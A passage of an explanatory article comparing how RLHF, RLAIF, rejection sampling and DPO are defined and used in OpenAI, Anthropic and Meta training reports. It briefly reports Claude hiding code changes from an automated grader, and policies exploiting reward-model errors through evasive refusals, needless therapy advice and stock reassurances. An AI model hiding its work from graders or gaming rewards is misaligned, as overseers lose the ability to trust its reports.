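A commenter objected that the post measured variety in the choice of next word, when a model can have many options for its next word and still end every story with a wedding. In the commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 was more repetitive than text-davinci-002, and only text-davinci-003's poems were all alike. The post's author had tried to compare whole replies by converting them to numerical representations of their meaning, but gave up because the measure put similar replies far apart. The author later added a note that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, released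 after the post, showed an RLHF model whose probabilities were less varied and less well calibrated.

None of these comparisons isolates the training method. Text-davinci-002 was built on a newer base model than the GPT-3 model janus compared it with, and OpenAI cautioned in the index that models trained by the same method might have learned from different data. Scale's comparison of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 has the same problem. When asked for a one-sentence summary, text-davinci-003 wrote an average of 42 words, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 was slightly worse at judging whether restaurant and shop reviews were positive, scoring 87.2 percent to text-davinci-002's 91.6 percent. PPO may have caused either difference, but so may any other changes OpenAI made between the two models.

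## Anthropic's repeated RLHF rounds and its separate name for AI feedback

In April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic described training its own chatbot in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Like OpenAI, Anthropic collected human comparisons, used them to train a reward model (which it calls a preference model), and then trained the chatbot using PPO with a small KL penalty. The main change was that Anthropic repeatedly collected new human comparisons, a process it called "iterated online RLHF". In December, Anthropic replaced some of the human comparisons with a model's and called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

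The April recipe also omitted two parts of InstructGPT's: fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and mixing pretraining text into the PPO stage. Anthropic's policies started from a "context-distilled" model, trained to predict text as it would after a long prompt of exemplary conversations. Chen and Lee's definition lists supervised fine-tuning as a component of RLHF, so the April recipe would not quite qualify, although the paper's title uses the term.

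### Where the comparisons came from

Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked one. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply. The preference model learned to score that reply lower.

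Anthropic gave its workers few instructions and did not screen them for agreement with its researchers. The two groups agreed about 63 percent of the time, which was low compared with OpenAI's work.

The comparisons fall into three groups, according to which model wrote the replies:

| Dataset | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
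| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, showing the best of several samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A succession of PPO-trained policies | 22,000 | None |

For the second group, the model usually wrote 16 replies, and a preference model trained on the base data picked the one to show. Bai and colleagues called this rejection sampling, but they did not fine-tune on the chosen replies, so in the terms used here it is best-of-N. In the blue-sky example, a model that gives the clear reply B 30 percent of the time has a more than 99 percent chance of giving it at least once in 16 attempts, and an accurate reward model would pick it.

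When the researchers tested best-of-N with 1, 4, 16 and 64 samples, crowdworkers preferred responses chosen from more samples. By a rough estimate, the final PPO policies did about as well as best-of-64 or better. The paper lists "rejection sampling" and "RLHF-finetuned" models as separate classes, although both depended on the same kind of human comparisons and reward model, so its use of "RLHF" requires training the policy.

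### Weekly rounds

Anthropic's researchers argued for new rounds because of over-optimization, which Stiennon and colleagues had already seen in summaries. Anthropic's researchers blamed it on a shortage of high-scoring replies in the preference model's training data. To measure the problem, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They trained a policy against one model and checked its replies with the other. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors in the training model.

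Fresh comparisons between high-scoring replies should fill the gap, so the researchers worked in a loop:

1. Train the best policy possible with the current preference model.
2. Put that policy in front of crowdworkers and collect new comparisons.
3. Add these to all the earlier comparisons and train new preference models.
4. Train new policies against the new preference models, and start again.

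Anthropic ran a new round of RLHF roughly once a week for about five weeks. It trained the preference models and policies afresh each round instead of continuing from the previous week's versions, and acknowledged that this was not the conventional meaning of "online". PPO can make a policy's replies less varied, so Anthropic kept the new data varied by showing workers several policies at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

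The online dataset contains no harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic's weekly feedback therefore renewed only half of what its title promises.

By the later rounds, choosing between replies had become harder. The final preference model predicted workers' choices correctly 74 percent of the time on the base data, 70 percent on the best-of-N data and 67 percent on the online data, as one would expect if later pairs more often contained two good replies. The model was still not fully reliable after the new rounds, because it predicted larger gains from training than crowdworkers reported. This was partly because the workers' conversations differed from the ones used to calculate the prediction.

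### The test of repeated against one-off data

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to earlier ones trained without the online data. The researchers pointed out that this was not a fair comparison, because the later policies had about 20 percent more data and better training settings.

They therefore ran a controlled test on helpfulness alone. One policy learned from the base dataset, with about 44,000 comparisons. The other learned from about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three datasets, which kept the total and the training settings the same. Crowdworkers again "clearly preferred" the policy trained on the mixture. The researchers plotted the gap but did not state its size in the text.

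This is good evidence that the gain came from better data and not simply from more data. It is weaker evidence that the repeated rounds themselves caused the gain, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-N sampling, which involved no PPO-trained policy, and the test had no arm with only base and best-of-N data. The two policies also trained on partly different prompts, since each policy's prompts came from its own comparison data. The crowdworkers had probably also improved during the project, as Bai and colleagues warned elsewhere in the paper, so the later comparisons may have been more reliable regardless of which model wrote the replies.

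Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic reported how often it had repeated the steps. It described the training as "iterated online", which made the repetition clear in a way that "RLHF" alone would not have.

### Critiques and revisions

The harmlessness data had a flaw that more rounds of the same task would not have fixed. Workers had always picked the worse reply, so the models learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. They could score well by replying "I can't answer that", and some early policies recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure.

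In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a model, without any human labels for harm, to explain its objections instead. They replaced those labels with short principles in plain English, which they called a constitution. They acknowledged choosing these principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way.

The first stage is supervised. It begins with a model that Anthropic had trained by ordinary RLHF only to be helpful, so it complies with almost any request. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify what is harmful in that answer, and it writes a critique saying that this is an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. They then ask it to rewrite the answer accordingly, and the new version advises against hacking. They run this process four times per prompt, drawing at random on 16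 principles.

The researchers did this for 182,831 prompts, of which people had written 42,496 and a language model had written the rest. They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests to keep the new model useful.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one, the model objected that a reply about shoplifting might be too intense for young children, though the conversation had not mentioned children. The first revision still usually removed most of the harmful content, and skipping the critique made little difference for large models. Anthropic kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

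This stage uses no comparisons or rewards, so it is neither RLHF nor RLAIF. On its own, it also doesn't meet the wide sense of RLHF, because no person judges the revised answers.

### A model as the judge

The second stage closely follows the April paper, apart from the source of the harmlessness comparisons:

1. The model from the first stage writes two replies to each harmful prompt.
2. A separate "feedback model", usually a pretrained model with no RLHF training, reads the conversation, both replies and one of another 16 principles. It has to answer a multiple-choice question about which reply fits the principle better.
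3. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label for that pair.
4. Anthropic mixes these labels with human comparisons for helpfulness, trains one preference model on all of them, and runs reinforcement learning against it with the settings from April.

A probability carries more information than a worker's click. Let $p$ be the probability that the feedback model gives to reply A, and let $\Delta$ be A's score minus B's. The Bradley–Terry loss then becomes

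$$\text{loss} = -p\,\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

With $p=1$ this is the loss used for human choices, which keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. With any $p$ between 0 and 1, the loss for that pair is lowest when the gap is $\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. That gap is 0.41 for a 60 percent preference and about 4.6 for a 99 percent preference.

When the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, its reasoning usually led it to one option. Its probabilities therefore came out close to 0 or 100 percent, and the policies trained on them gave more extreme replies. Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by limiting these probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent.

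Crowdworkers found the resulting policies less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels for both qualities. However, the instructions to workers had also changed. For these evaluations, Anthropic told workers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one when both were harmless. The human labels used to train the other policies were collected earlier, when workers had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. New human labels collected under the new instruction might have narrowed the gap, but the paper does not include a policy trained on such labels.

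AI feedback also did not prevent over-optimization. Models trained for too long scolded users or added stock reassurances, telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to hostile questions.

### Why this change got a new name

Bai and colleagues wrote that once the labels exist, the rest of the pipeline is "exactly the same as RLHF". The reward model had the same role, and the policy was trained the same way. The new name, RLAIF, reflects a change in the answer to only the first of the four questions, who judged the outputs.

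The preference model, which the paper calls a "hybrid", learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people supplied about 43 percent of the total. People had also written the principles and many of the prompts, and their comparisons had trained the helpful model used in the first stage. By the definitions used here, the finished policy had gone through RLHF for helpfulness, even in the narrow sense, and RLAIF for harmlessness. Anthropic could have kept the old name with some justification, but readers would then have had no warning that people labelled none of the comparisons about harm.

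The boundary between RLHF and AI feedback was arguably never sharp, since, as the paper observes, the reward in ordinary RLHF already comes from a model rather than directly from a person. But an RLHF reward model is fitted to people's judgements of particular replies. The feedback model in this set-up had no such judgements of harm to learn from, and applied a written rule to cases nobody had labelled.

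Anthropic was less strict about the algorithm. In April, Bai and colleagues noted that Google's LaMDA chatbot had used supervised techniques "rather than using reinforcement learning", and that its human data consisted of ratings, not comparisons. In December, the same research group cited LaMDA among systems trained with "the widely used" RLHF method. This may have been a loose citation, but such uses are also how "RLHF" comes to mean human feedback in general.

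The AI judge would also have made repeated rounds much faster by removing the wait for crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues proposed updating the preference model with new AI feedback as the policy changed, but left this for later work.

### How Anthropic describes later Claude models

These two papers explain research models in detail. The documents that accompany Anthropic's products, the Claude models, give much less.

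Anthropic's Claude 3 model card, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), comes closest to the 2022 papers. It credits "human feedback techniques" with eliciting helpful, harmless and honest replies, and describes Constitutional AI as a technique used "during reinforcement learning". It also describes contractors "selecting preferred model outputs" and says that some of their work was used in model training. Its account of training mentions "RLHF" only in a reference to Anthropic's published research, and does not name PPO or any other algorithm. The card does not use the term RLAIF. A reader of the 2022 papers could guess at the method, but the card does not confirm that Claude 3 was trained the same way.

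Anthropic also summarizes its models on a website called the Transparency Hub. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, it listed data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the training data. Anthropic therefore paid people for data, but it is unclear from this entry whether they compared replies, wrote them or did something else. The entry names no algorithm, but that means little because one wouldn't be expected in a description of data.

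Anthropic (2026) writes that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, "underwent substantial post-training" (everything done to a model after pretraining) to become an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution. By 2026 this was the hub's standard wording, also used in the entries for Claude Opus 5 in July, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and the earlier Opus 4.7.

| Model and document | Words used | RLHF named? | AI feedback named? | Algorithm named? |
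|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 (2024), training sections of the model card | "human feedback techniques" | Only as earlier research | As Constitutional AI | No |
| Claude 4 (2025), data entry on the hub | "data-labeling services and paid contractors" | No | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), training entry on the hub | "substantial post-training" | No | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), training entry on the hub | "substantial post-training" | No | No | No |
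| Claude Haiku 5.5 (October 2026), training entry on the hub | "substantial post-training" | No | No | No |

In the 2022 paper, the constitution was part of a specific procedure, in which a model applied a set of written principles to pairs of replies. On the hub, "constitution" describes the behaviour Anthropic wanted. Human comparisons, AI comparisons or plain imitation could all be used to train that behaviour, so the word does not by itself imply RLAIF.

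The hub entries are also only summaries. Anthropic's full system cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 have separate sections on training and on crowd workers, so Anthropic discloses more than the standard sentence.

Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Opus 5 includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" in its description of the text used. Opus 5 therefore went through reinforcement learning, and preference data played some part in it. The phrase does not show whether the preferences came from people or models, or how the policy was updated.

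The hub's section on the honesty of Claude Sonnet 5.5, another September release, mentions a third kind of judge. During some training exercises, Anthropic saw Claude hide code changes from "the automated system that graded its work". At least some of the feedback in Claude's training therefore came from an automated grader, but the summary does not specify whether that grader was a program running tests, a language model or both.

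## Rejection sampling as RLHF in Llama 2

In July 2023 Meta released a family of chatbots called Llama 2-Chat, with a much fuller account of their training than most developers give. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, put most of that account under the heading "Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback". They updated the policy with two methods, PPO and rejection sampling. Rejection sampling picks out a model's best answers and trains the model to imitate them. OpenAI had done much the same for text-davinci-002 and called it supervised fine-tuning, but Touvron and colleagues called it a reinforcement learning algorithm. For most of the project, rejection sampling was the only one of the two methods they used.

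### A million comparisons and two reward models

Meta began with demonstrations but stopped after collecting 27,540. The researchers checked 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so they decided to spend more of the annotators' time on comparisons.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two replies and chose one. The replies came from two variants of the model, sampled at different temperatures for variety. The annotator also rated how much better the chosen reply was: significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, more than the entire dataset for Anthropic's April 2022 paper. Near-ties became much more common as the models improved and both replies were more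 often good.

Annotators judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, because a detailed answer about making a bomb may be helpful but is not safe. Meta trained a separate reward model for each quality. The helpfulness model predicted the annotator's choice in 63.2 percent of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 56.2 percent for the safety model. The safety model did slightly better on safety comparisons, with 64.5 percent against 62.8 percent.

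Touvron and colleagues also trained the reward models on public datasets, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. They wanted a reward model that predicted people's preferences among Llama 2-Chat's outputs in particular, but they kept the outside data because they saw no harm from it. Some of the human judgements used in training Llama 2-Chat were therefore about other models' replies.

The four-level ratings entered the training through a change to the Bradley–Terry loss:

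$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ grows with the annotator's rating. Without it, a lead of three points leaves the reward model little reason to widen the gap. With a margin of 3, the same pair has the loss of a tie, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta tried a small and a large set of margins on the helpfulness model. These are the results for the large set:

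| Annotator's rating | Margin | Accuracy without margin (%) | Accuracy with margin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 79.1 | 80.7 |
| Better | 2 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 59.8 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 54.5 | 54.3 |
| All pairs | | 62.5 | 62.9 |

The margin helped a little on clear cases and hurt slightly on the closest ones. It also pushed the reward model towards more extreme scores, which Touvron and colleagues flagged as a possible problem for PPO, since PPO can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards. Rejection sampling is less affected because it uses only the order of the scores.

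### Picking the best of several answers

Touvron and colleagues cited Anthropic's "rejection sampling", which had stopped at picking the best reply, and went "one step further" by fine-tuning on the selected replies. One round went like this:

1. The most recent 70-billion-parameter model wrote $K$ answers to each prompt.
2. The best reward model available at the time scored every answer.
3. Meta kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and set the rest aside.
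4. The model trained on the kept answers as if they were demonstrations, using next-token prediction.

The paper plots the rewards for up to 100 samples per prompt but does not give $K$, the number of samples per prompt that Meta used in training. The gap between the best and the median score widens with more samples, and Touvron and colleagues interpreted that gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best sample. Temperature also mattered, because a model that repeats itself produces few distinct samples to choose from. For a model that had already been through RLHF, the best temperature for drawing between 10 and 100 samples was 1.2 to 1.3.

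The blue-sky example shows how strong the selection is. Suppose the model draws four replies and the reward model again scores B at 2, A at 1 and C at 0. The probability that none of the four is B is $0.7^4$, or about 0.240, so rejection sampling picks B with probability of about 0.760. It picks C only if all four replies are C, which has probability $0.2^4$, and it picks A in the remaining cases.

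| Reply | Original probability | Chance of being kept, best of 4 | Chance of being kept, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct but vague) | 0.5 | 0.2385 | 0.003 |
| B (correct and clear) | 0.3 | 0.760 | 0.997 |
| C (changes the subject) | 0.2 | 0.0016 | about 0 |

A model that imitated the kept replies perfectly would have the probabilities in the third column. These don't depend on the size of B's lead, so they would be the same if B scored 200 instead of 2. A policy trained with PPO and a KL penalty would move further towards B if B's score were that much higher. Rejection sampling as the paper describes it has no KL penalty, and the number of samples largely determines how far the policy moves.

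### Breadth, depth and repetition

Touvron and colleagues contrasted their "two RL algorithms" by breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has more breadth because it samples $K$ answers to each prompt, while PPO samples one. PPO has more depth because each new answer comes from a policy that has already been trained on the previous ones. Unlike PPO, each round of rejection sampling is offline, because one fixed model writes all the answers before training on them begins.

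They added that the difference was "less pronounced" because they repeated the process. The toy example supports this up to a point. If the model with probabilities 0.2385, 0.760 and 0.0016 draws four more replies per prompt, B wins 99.7 percent of the time. The original model would need 16 draws per prompt to get the same result, while the two rounds use eight in total. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, likewise found that resampling from the latest model was far more sample-efficient than always drawing from the starting one.

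Rejection sampling and PPO still differed a good deal in how often Meta updated the model that generated the samples. Meta updated it only once per version for rejection sampling, but after every batch of 512 replies during PPO, which ran for 200 to 400 batches.

### From RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5

Meta numbered the successive models RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. The paper says that it used only rejection sampling "until RLHF (V4)" and afterwards ran PPO on top of the model that rejection sampling had produced. Elsewhere it labels the latest model "RLHF-V5 with PPO", so the most natural reading is this:

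| Version | How the policy learned | Where the selected answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Rejection sampling | The supervised model |
| V2 | Rejection sampling | V1 |
| V3 | Rejection sampling | V2 only |
| V4 | Rejection sampling | The best answers from all earlier rounds |
| V5 | Rejection sampling, then PPO | The best answers from all earlier rounds, then the policy's own new replies during PPO |

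V3 was better overall but had become worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. After V3, Meta therefore added the top answers from earlier rounds back into the training data. Touvron and colleagues reported considerable improvements but gave no figures. A passing remark in the paper indicates that Meta trained each version afresh from the base model, which would explain why an ability missing from the latest answers could disappear.

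Meta sampled answers only from the 70-billion-parameter model. It trained the smaller models, with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, on the answers from the 70-billion model that the reward model had selected. For the smaller models this stage was distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one. The reward model did not score their own answers until PPO, which Meta ran on every size.

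How Meta updated the policy depended on the training stage and the size of the model. People judged the outputs, and Meta, like Anthropic, gathered new comparisons on its latest models before training the next version.

Meta used the reward models to pick answers for rejection sampling and to supply the reward for PPO, where the safety score took priority on risky prompts and on any reply that scored below 0.15 for safety. It also used the safety reward model to filter answers in a technique called safety context distillation. The model answered a risky prompt with an added instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", and Meta trained it to give the same answer without the instruction only if that answer scored higher than the original. This amounts to another round of selection followed by imitation, and Meta counted it as a refinement of its "RLHF pipeline".

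### Who judged the successive versions

To track progress from version to version, Meta compared its models with ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. It first scored the answers with its own reward models, and by those scores Llama 2-Chat won more than half the comparisons for both safety and helpfulness after V3. But Meta had used reward models like these to choose the training answers, so a policy that exploited their mistakes would also have scored well.

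Touvron and colleagues took some precautions against the risk. They had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale and found that the reward scores generally rose with the ratings. They also tracked the scores of a separate reward model trained on public data and saw no sign that these were diverging from the scores of their own models. As a more neutral judge, they used GPT-4. Llama 2-Chat's win rate was lower with GPT-4 as judge than with Meta's reward models, but the latest version still won more than 60 percent of the time.

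Human raters judged the model less favorably than GPT-4 did. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, with three raters for each, the 70-billion-parameter model beat ChatGPT 36 percent of the time, tied 31.5 percent and lost 32.5 percent. Excluding ties, its win rate was about 53 percent. The prompts differed from those GPT-4 saw, so the two results are not strictly comparable, and they included no coding or reasoning questions. The raters also often disagreed. Their agreement score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 means perfect agreement, and was lowest for close contests such as this one.

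These results support Meta's claim that the whole process produced a competitive chatbot, but they are much weaker evidence of how much each algorithm contributed. Meta could train each new version with more comparisons and better reward models, and after V3 it also introduced a separate technique to help the model keep following instructions over a long conversation. The paper's discussion of the results gives no figure for how much PPO improved the model beyond rejection sampling.

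Meta also tested how varied the replies were, which bears on the earlier argument about mode collapse. It gave each version of the model ten creative prompts and ten factual ones, and drew 25 replies to each at a range of temperatures. Later versions increasingly gave the same reply to factual prompts even at higher temperatures, but raising the temperature still produced varied answers to creative prompts. RLHF in this broad sense reduced variety unevenly, although the finding does not separate the effects of the two algorithms.

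### Reinforcement learning or filtered imitation

At the start of the project, many of Meta's researchers preferred supervised training and saw reinforcement learning as "a somewhat shadowy field", but they concluded that it had "proved highly effective". Their main explanation was that people can recognise a better answer without being able to write one, so comparisons can train a model to write better than its annotators. This is a plausible argument for learning from comparisons, but it applies equally to a model trained to imitate the preferred answers, so it does not settle whether what Meta did before PPO was reinforcement learning.

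There is a mathematical case for counting Llama 2's rejection sampling as reinforcement learning. A basic policy gradient algorithm samples a reply from the current policy and raises its probability in proportion to its reward. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning has a similar formula, but its replies come from a fixed dataset and carry no reward. If the current model wrote the replies and a filter kept the good ones, the filter acts as a reward of 1 for the replies it keeps and 0 for those it discards. The first supervised step then points in the same direction as a policy gradient step.

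The resemblance persists, more weakly, as training goes on. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following work by Qin and Springenberg, proves that imitating filtered replies raises a lower bound on the expected reward. Let $q$ be the model that wrote the replies, $\pi$ the policy in training, and $R(y)$ a reward of 1 for acceptable replies and 0 for others. Since $u \ge 1+\log u$ for any positive $u$,

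$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\,R(y) \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y)R(y)\left[1+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

The only part of the right-hand side that training can change is the average of $\log \pi(y)$ over the accepted replies, which is what supervised fine-tuning increases. Suppose that only B is acceptable in the toy example. Both sides start at 0.30. When the policy gives B 60 percent of the time, its expected reward is 0.60 but the bound is only 0.51. When it always gives B, the expected reward is 1 and the bound is 0.66. The bound loosens as the policy moves away from the model that produced the data, as *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also notes when summarising Qin and Springenberg's method. Drawing new samples from the improved policy closes the gap again, so repeating the process strengthens the case for calling it reinforcement learning.

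This argument does not fit Llama 2 exactly. The proof assumes that each reply is judged acceptable or not on its own merits, but best-of-$K$ keeps the highest-scoring of $K$ replies even if all of them are poor. And if each version restarted from the base model, even the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on answers that a different version had generated.

One reason to call rejection sampling "filtered imitation" is that its update uses the same loss function as instruction tuning, as Lambert notes. The update also gives every kept answer the same weight. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient whose weight is always 1, with no baseline to show whether an answer was better than the model's usual ones. In the toy example, PPO would make the below-average reply A slightly less likely, whereas rejection sampling with four draws keeps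 A for about 24 percent of prompts and trains the model to imitate it at full weight.

Rejection sampling is simple, and by removing bad attempts it also avoids one way that training can fail. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which studies how to learn from both good and bad attempts, notes that training can fail catastrophically when it lowers probabilities without limit. The paper also treats ordinary supervised fine-tuning as one end of a range, where every reward is 1 and the data does not depend on the model, and describes the method as more interesting when a model generates the data.

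Sources since Llama 2 still differ on whether rejection sampling counts as RLHF. Lin and colleagues list it alongside PPO as an "RLHF algorithm", and *OpenRLHF* (2024), a software framework for RLHF, includes it among its methods. Lambert's course slides, RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, instead place it in a sequence that is "a natural step before full RLHF", and say that reinforcement learning will later replace rejection sampling.

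Some recent model reports separate rejection sampling from reinforcement learning even more firmly, although they describe judging answers with automatic checks instead of human preferences. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes training an agent to operate a computer in repeated rounds, restarting from the same base model each time and adding new successful attempts to the old ones. This is very close to what Meta did for V4, but *CUA-Master* calls it supervised fine-tuning and reserves the term "reinforcement learning" for a later online stage. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents in the physical world, describes sampling four answers per question, filtering them and retraining the model on those that pass. It says that this step "bridges the two RL stages", which places the step outside both.

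For the 70-billion-parameter model, "reinforcement learning" is a defensible name for the cycle as a whole, although each round on its own only trained the model to imitate selected answers. The model's answers were scored, the scores determined which answers the next version was trained on, and that version then produced new answers. Meta also stated that it had repeated this cycle, which OpenAI never said of text-davinci-002. The label is hard to justify for the smaller models before PPO, because they learned only from a larger model's selected answers.

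Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, argues that people should not fixate on developers' choice of algorithm, which it attributes mostly to a preference for simplicity. That may be good advice for someone building a model, but readers of Meta's model card cannot tell which algorithm Meta used. In the card, Meta writes that the tuned models use "supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF)", and names neither rejection sampling nor PPO. This description is accurate even in the narrow sense of RLHF, because Meta finished with PPO. But Meta already called the first four versions "RLHF", so it could have used the same words if it had stopped at V4.

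## How Direct Preference Optimization came to be counted as RLHF

Both of Meta's methods for updating the Llama 2 chatbots needed a reward model. Two months before Meta released the chatbots, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) described a method, DPO, that doesn't need one. DPO trains the policy on pairs of replies, using a loss much like the one that fits a reward model. The paper presented DPO as a way to avoid reinforcement learning. Within a year, other researchers were calling DPO a kind of RLHF, and their best argument comes from its derivation.

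### From the objective to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from InstructGPT's KL-penalized objective, without the pretraining term. For a single prompt $x$, this objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model.

A formula for the best policy was already known. It multiplies each reply's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to get a weight $w$, then divides by the total of the weights, $Z$, so that the results add up to 1:

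$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{w(x,y)}{Z(x)},\qquad w(x,y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}w(x,y')$$

To check that no policy does better, take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this expression into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

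For the blue-sky prompt with $\beta=1$, the calculation looks like this:

| Reply | Reference probability | Score | Reference × exp(score) | Best probability | Log of best ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct but vague) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.36 | −0.329 |
| B (correct and clear) | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.59 | 0.671 |
| C (changes the subject) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.05 | −1.329 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z=3.776$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the best policy's probabilities. The logarithm of 3.776 is 1.329, which is also the total that the best policy reached in the InstructGPT example.

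A real model has far too many possible replies to add up, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that even estimating $Z$ is expensive. Their idea was to use the formula in reverse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only the gap between two rewards affects which reply a judge picks. $Z$ depends on the prompt but not on the reply, so it cancels when we subtract one reply's reward from another's. If we then put the policy in training in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, the reward model's loss becomes a loss for the policy:

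$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

A developer can calculate the DPO loss from a recorded preference pair and the four probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to its two responses. The log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, multiplied by $\beta$, serves as the reward, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

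Suppose a judge preferred B to C. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.693. At the best policy, the gap between the log ratios is $0.671-(-1.329)=2$, the same as the gap between the two scores, and the loss is 0.127. The last column of the table is each score minus 1.329. That shift changes nothing, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary.

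Each training step makes the chosen reply more probable and the rejected one less so. Pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round get the most weight. In the example, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.12 at the best policy. This weighting matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder method that raised one probability and lowered the other without weighting the pairs. When they asked that model to summarize a Reddit post about a relationship, it wrote "girl" and then repeated "when" over and over.

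### What the equivalence needs

DPO is equivalent to fitting a reward model and then optimizing against it only under certain assumptions. The proof requires that $\beta$ is above zero, that the reference model gives every reply some probability, that the policy can represent any distribution over replies, and that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) add that the two methods share a solution only "where there is no optimization error", meaning that training reaches the minimum of the loss.

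The Bradley–Terry assumption affects DPO more than it may seem to. If B scores 2 and C scores 0, the model predicts that judges will pick B in 88 percent of comparisons. If the recorded choices match that proportion, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 2. If the judges pick B every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the policy learns to drop C altogether, whatever the value of $\beta$. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) mentions a variant of DPO called identity preference optimization, whose inventors thought it a mistake to turn pairwise choices into scores through Bradley–Terry and wrote a loss that avoids doing so.

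The equivalence also depends on having enough comparisons. If the data compares only B with C, a policy that gives A 72.7 percent of the time, B 25 percent and C 2.3 percent has the same loss of 0.127 as the best policy, because B is still about 11 times as probable as C. Yet this policy gives B, the clear reply, less often than the untrained model did. Comparisons between A and B would rule this out, but no dataset covers every reply a real model could give. Cen and colleagues report that researchers have seen DPO make preferred answers less likely in practice, and that one remedy adds a term to the loss to prevent this.

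### An alternative to RLHF that solves "the RLHF problem"

Rafailov and colleagues called DPO "a simple RL-free algorithm" and used "RLHF" in the narrow sense, which excludes DPO. In their outline of DPO, the reference model generates two replies to each prompt, people choose between them, and the policy trains on those choices. They expected developers to save effort by reusing public datasets. When the model that generated a dataset's replies was unavailable, they fine-tuned a model on the preferred replies and used it as the reference model instead.

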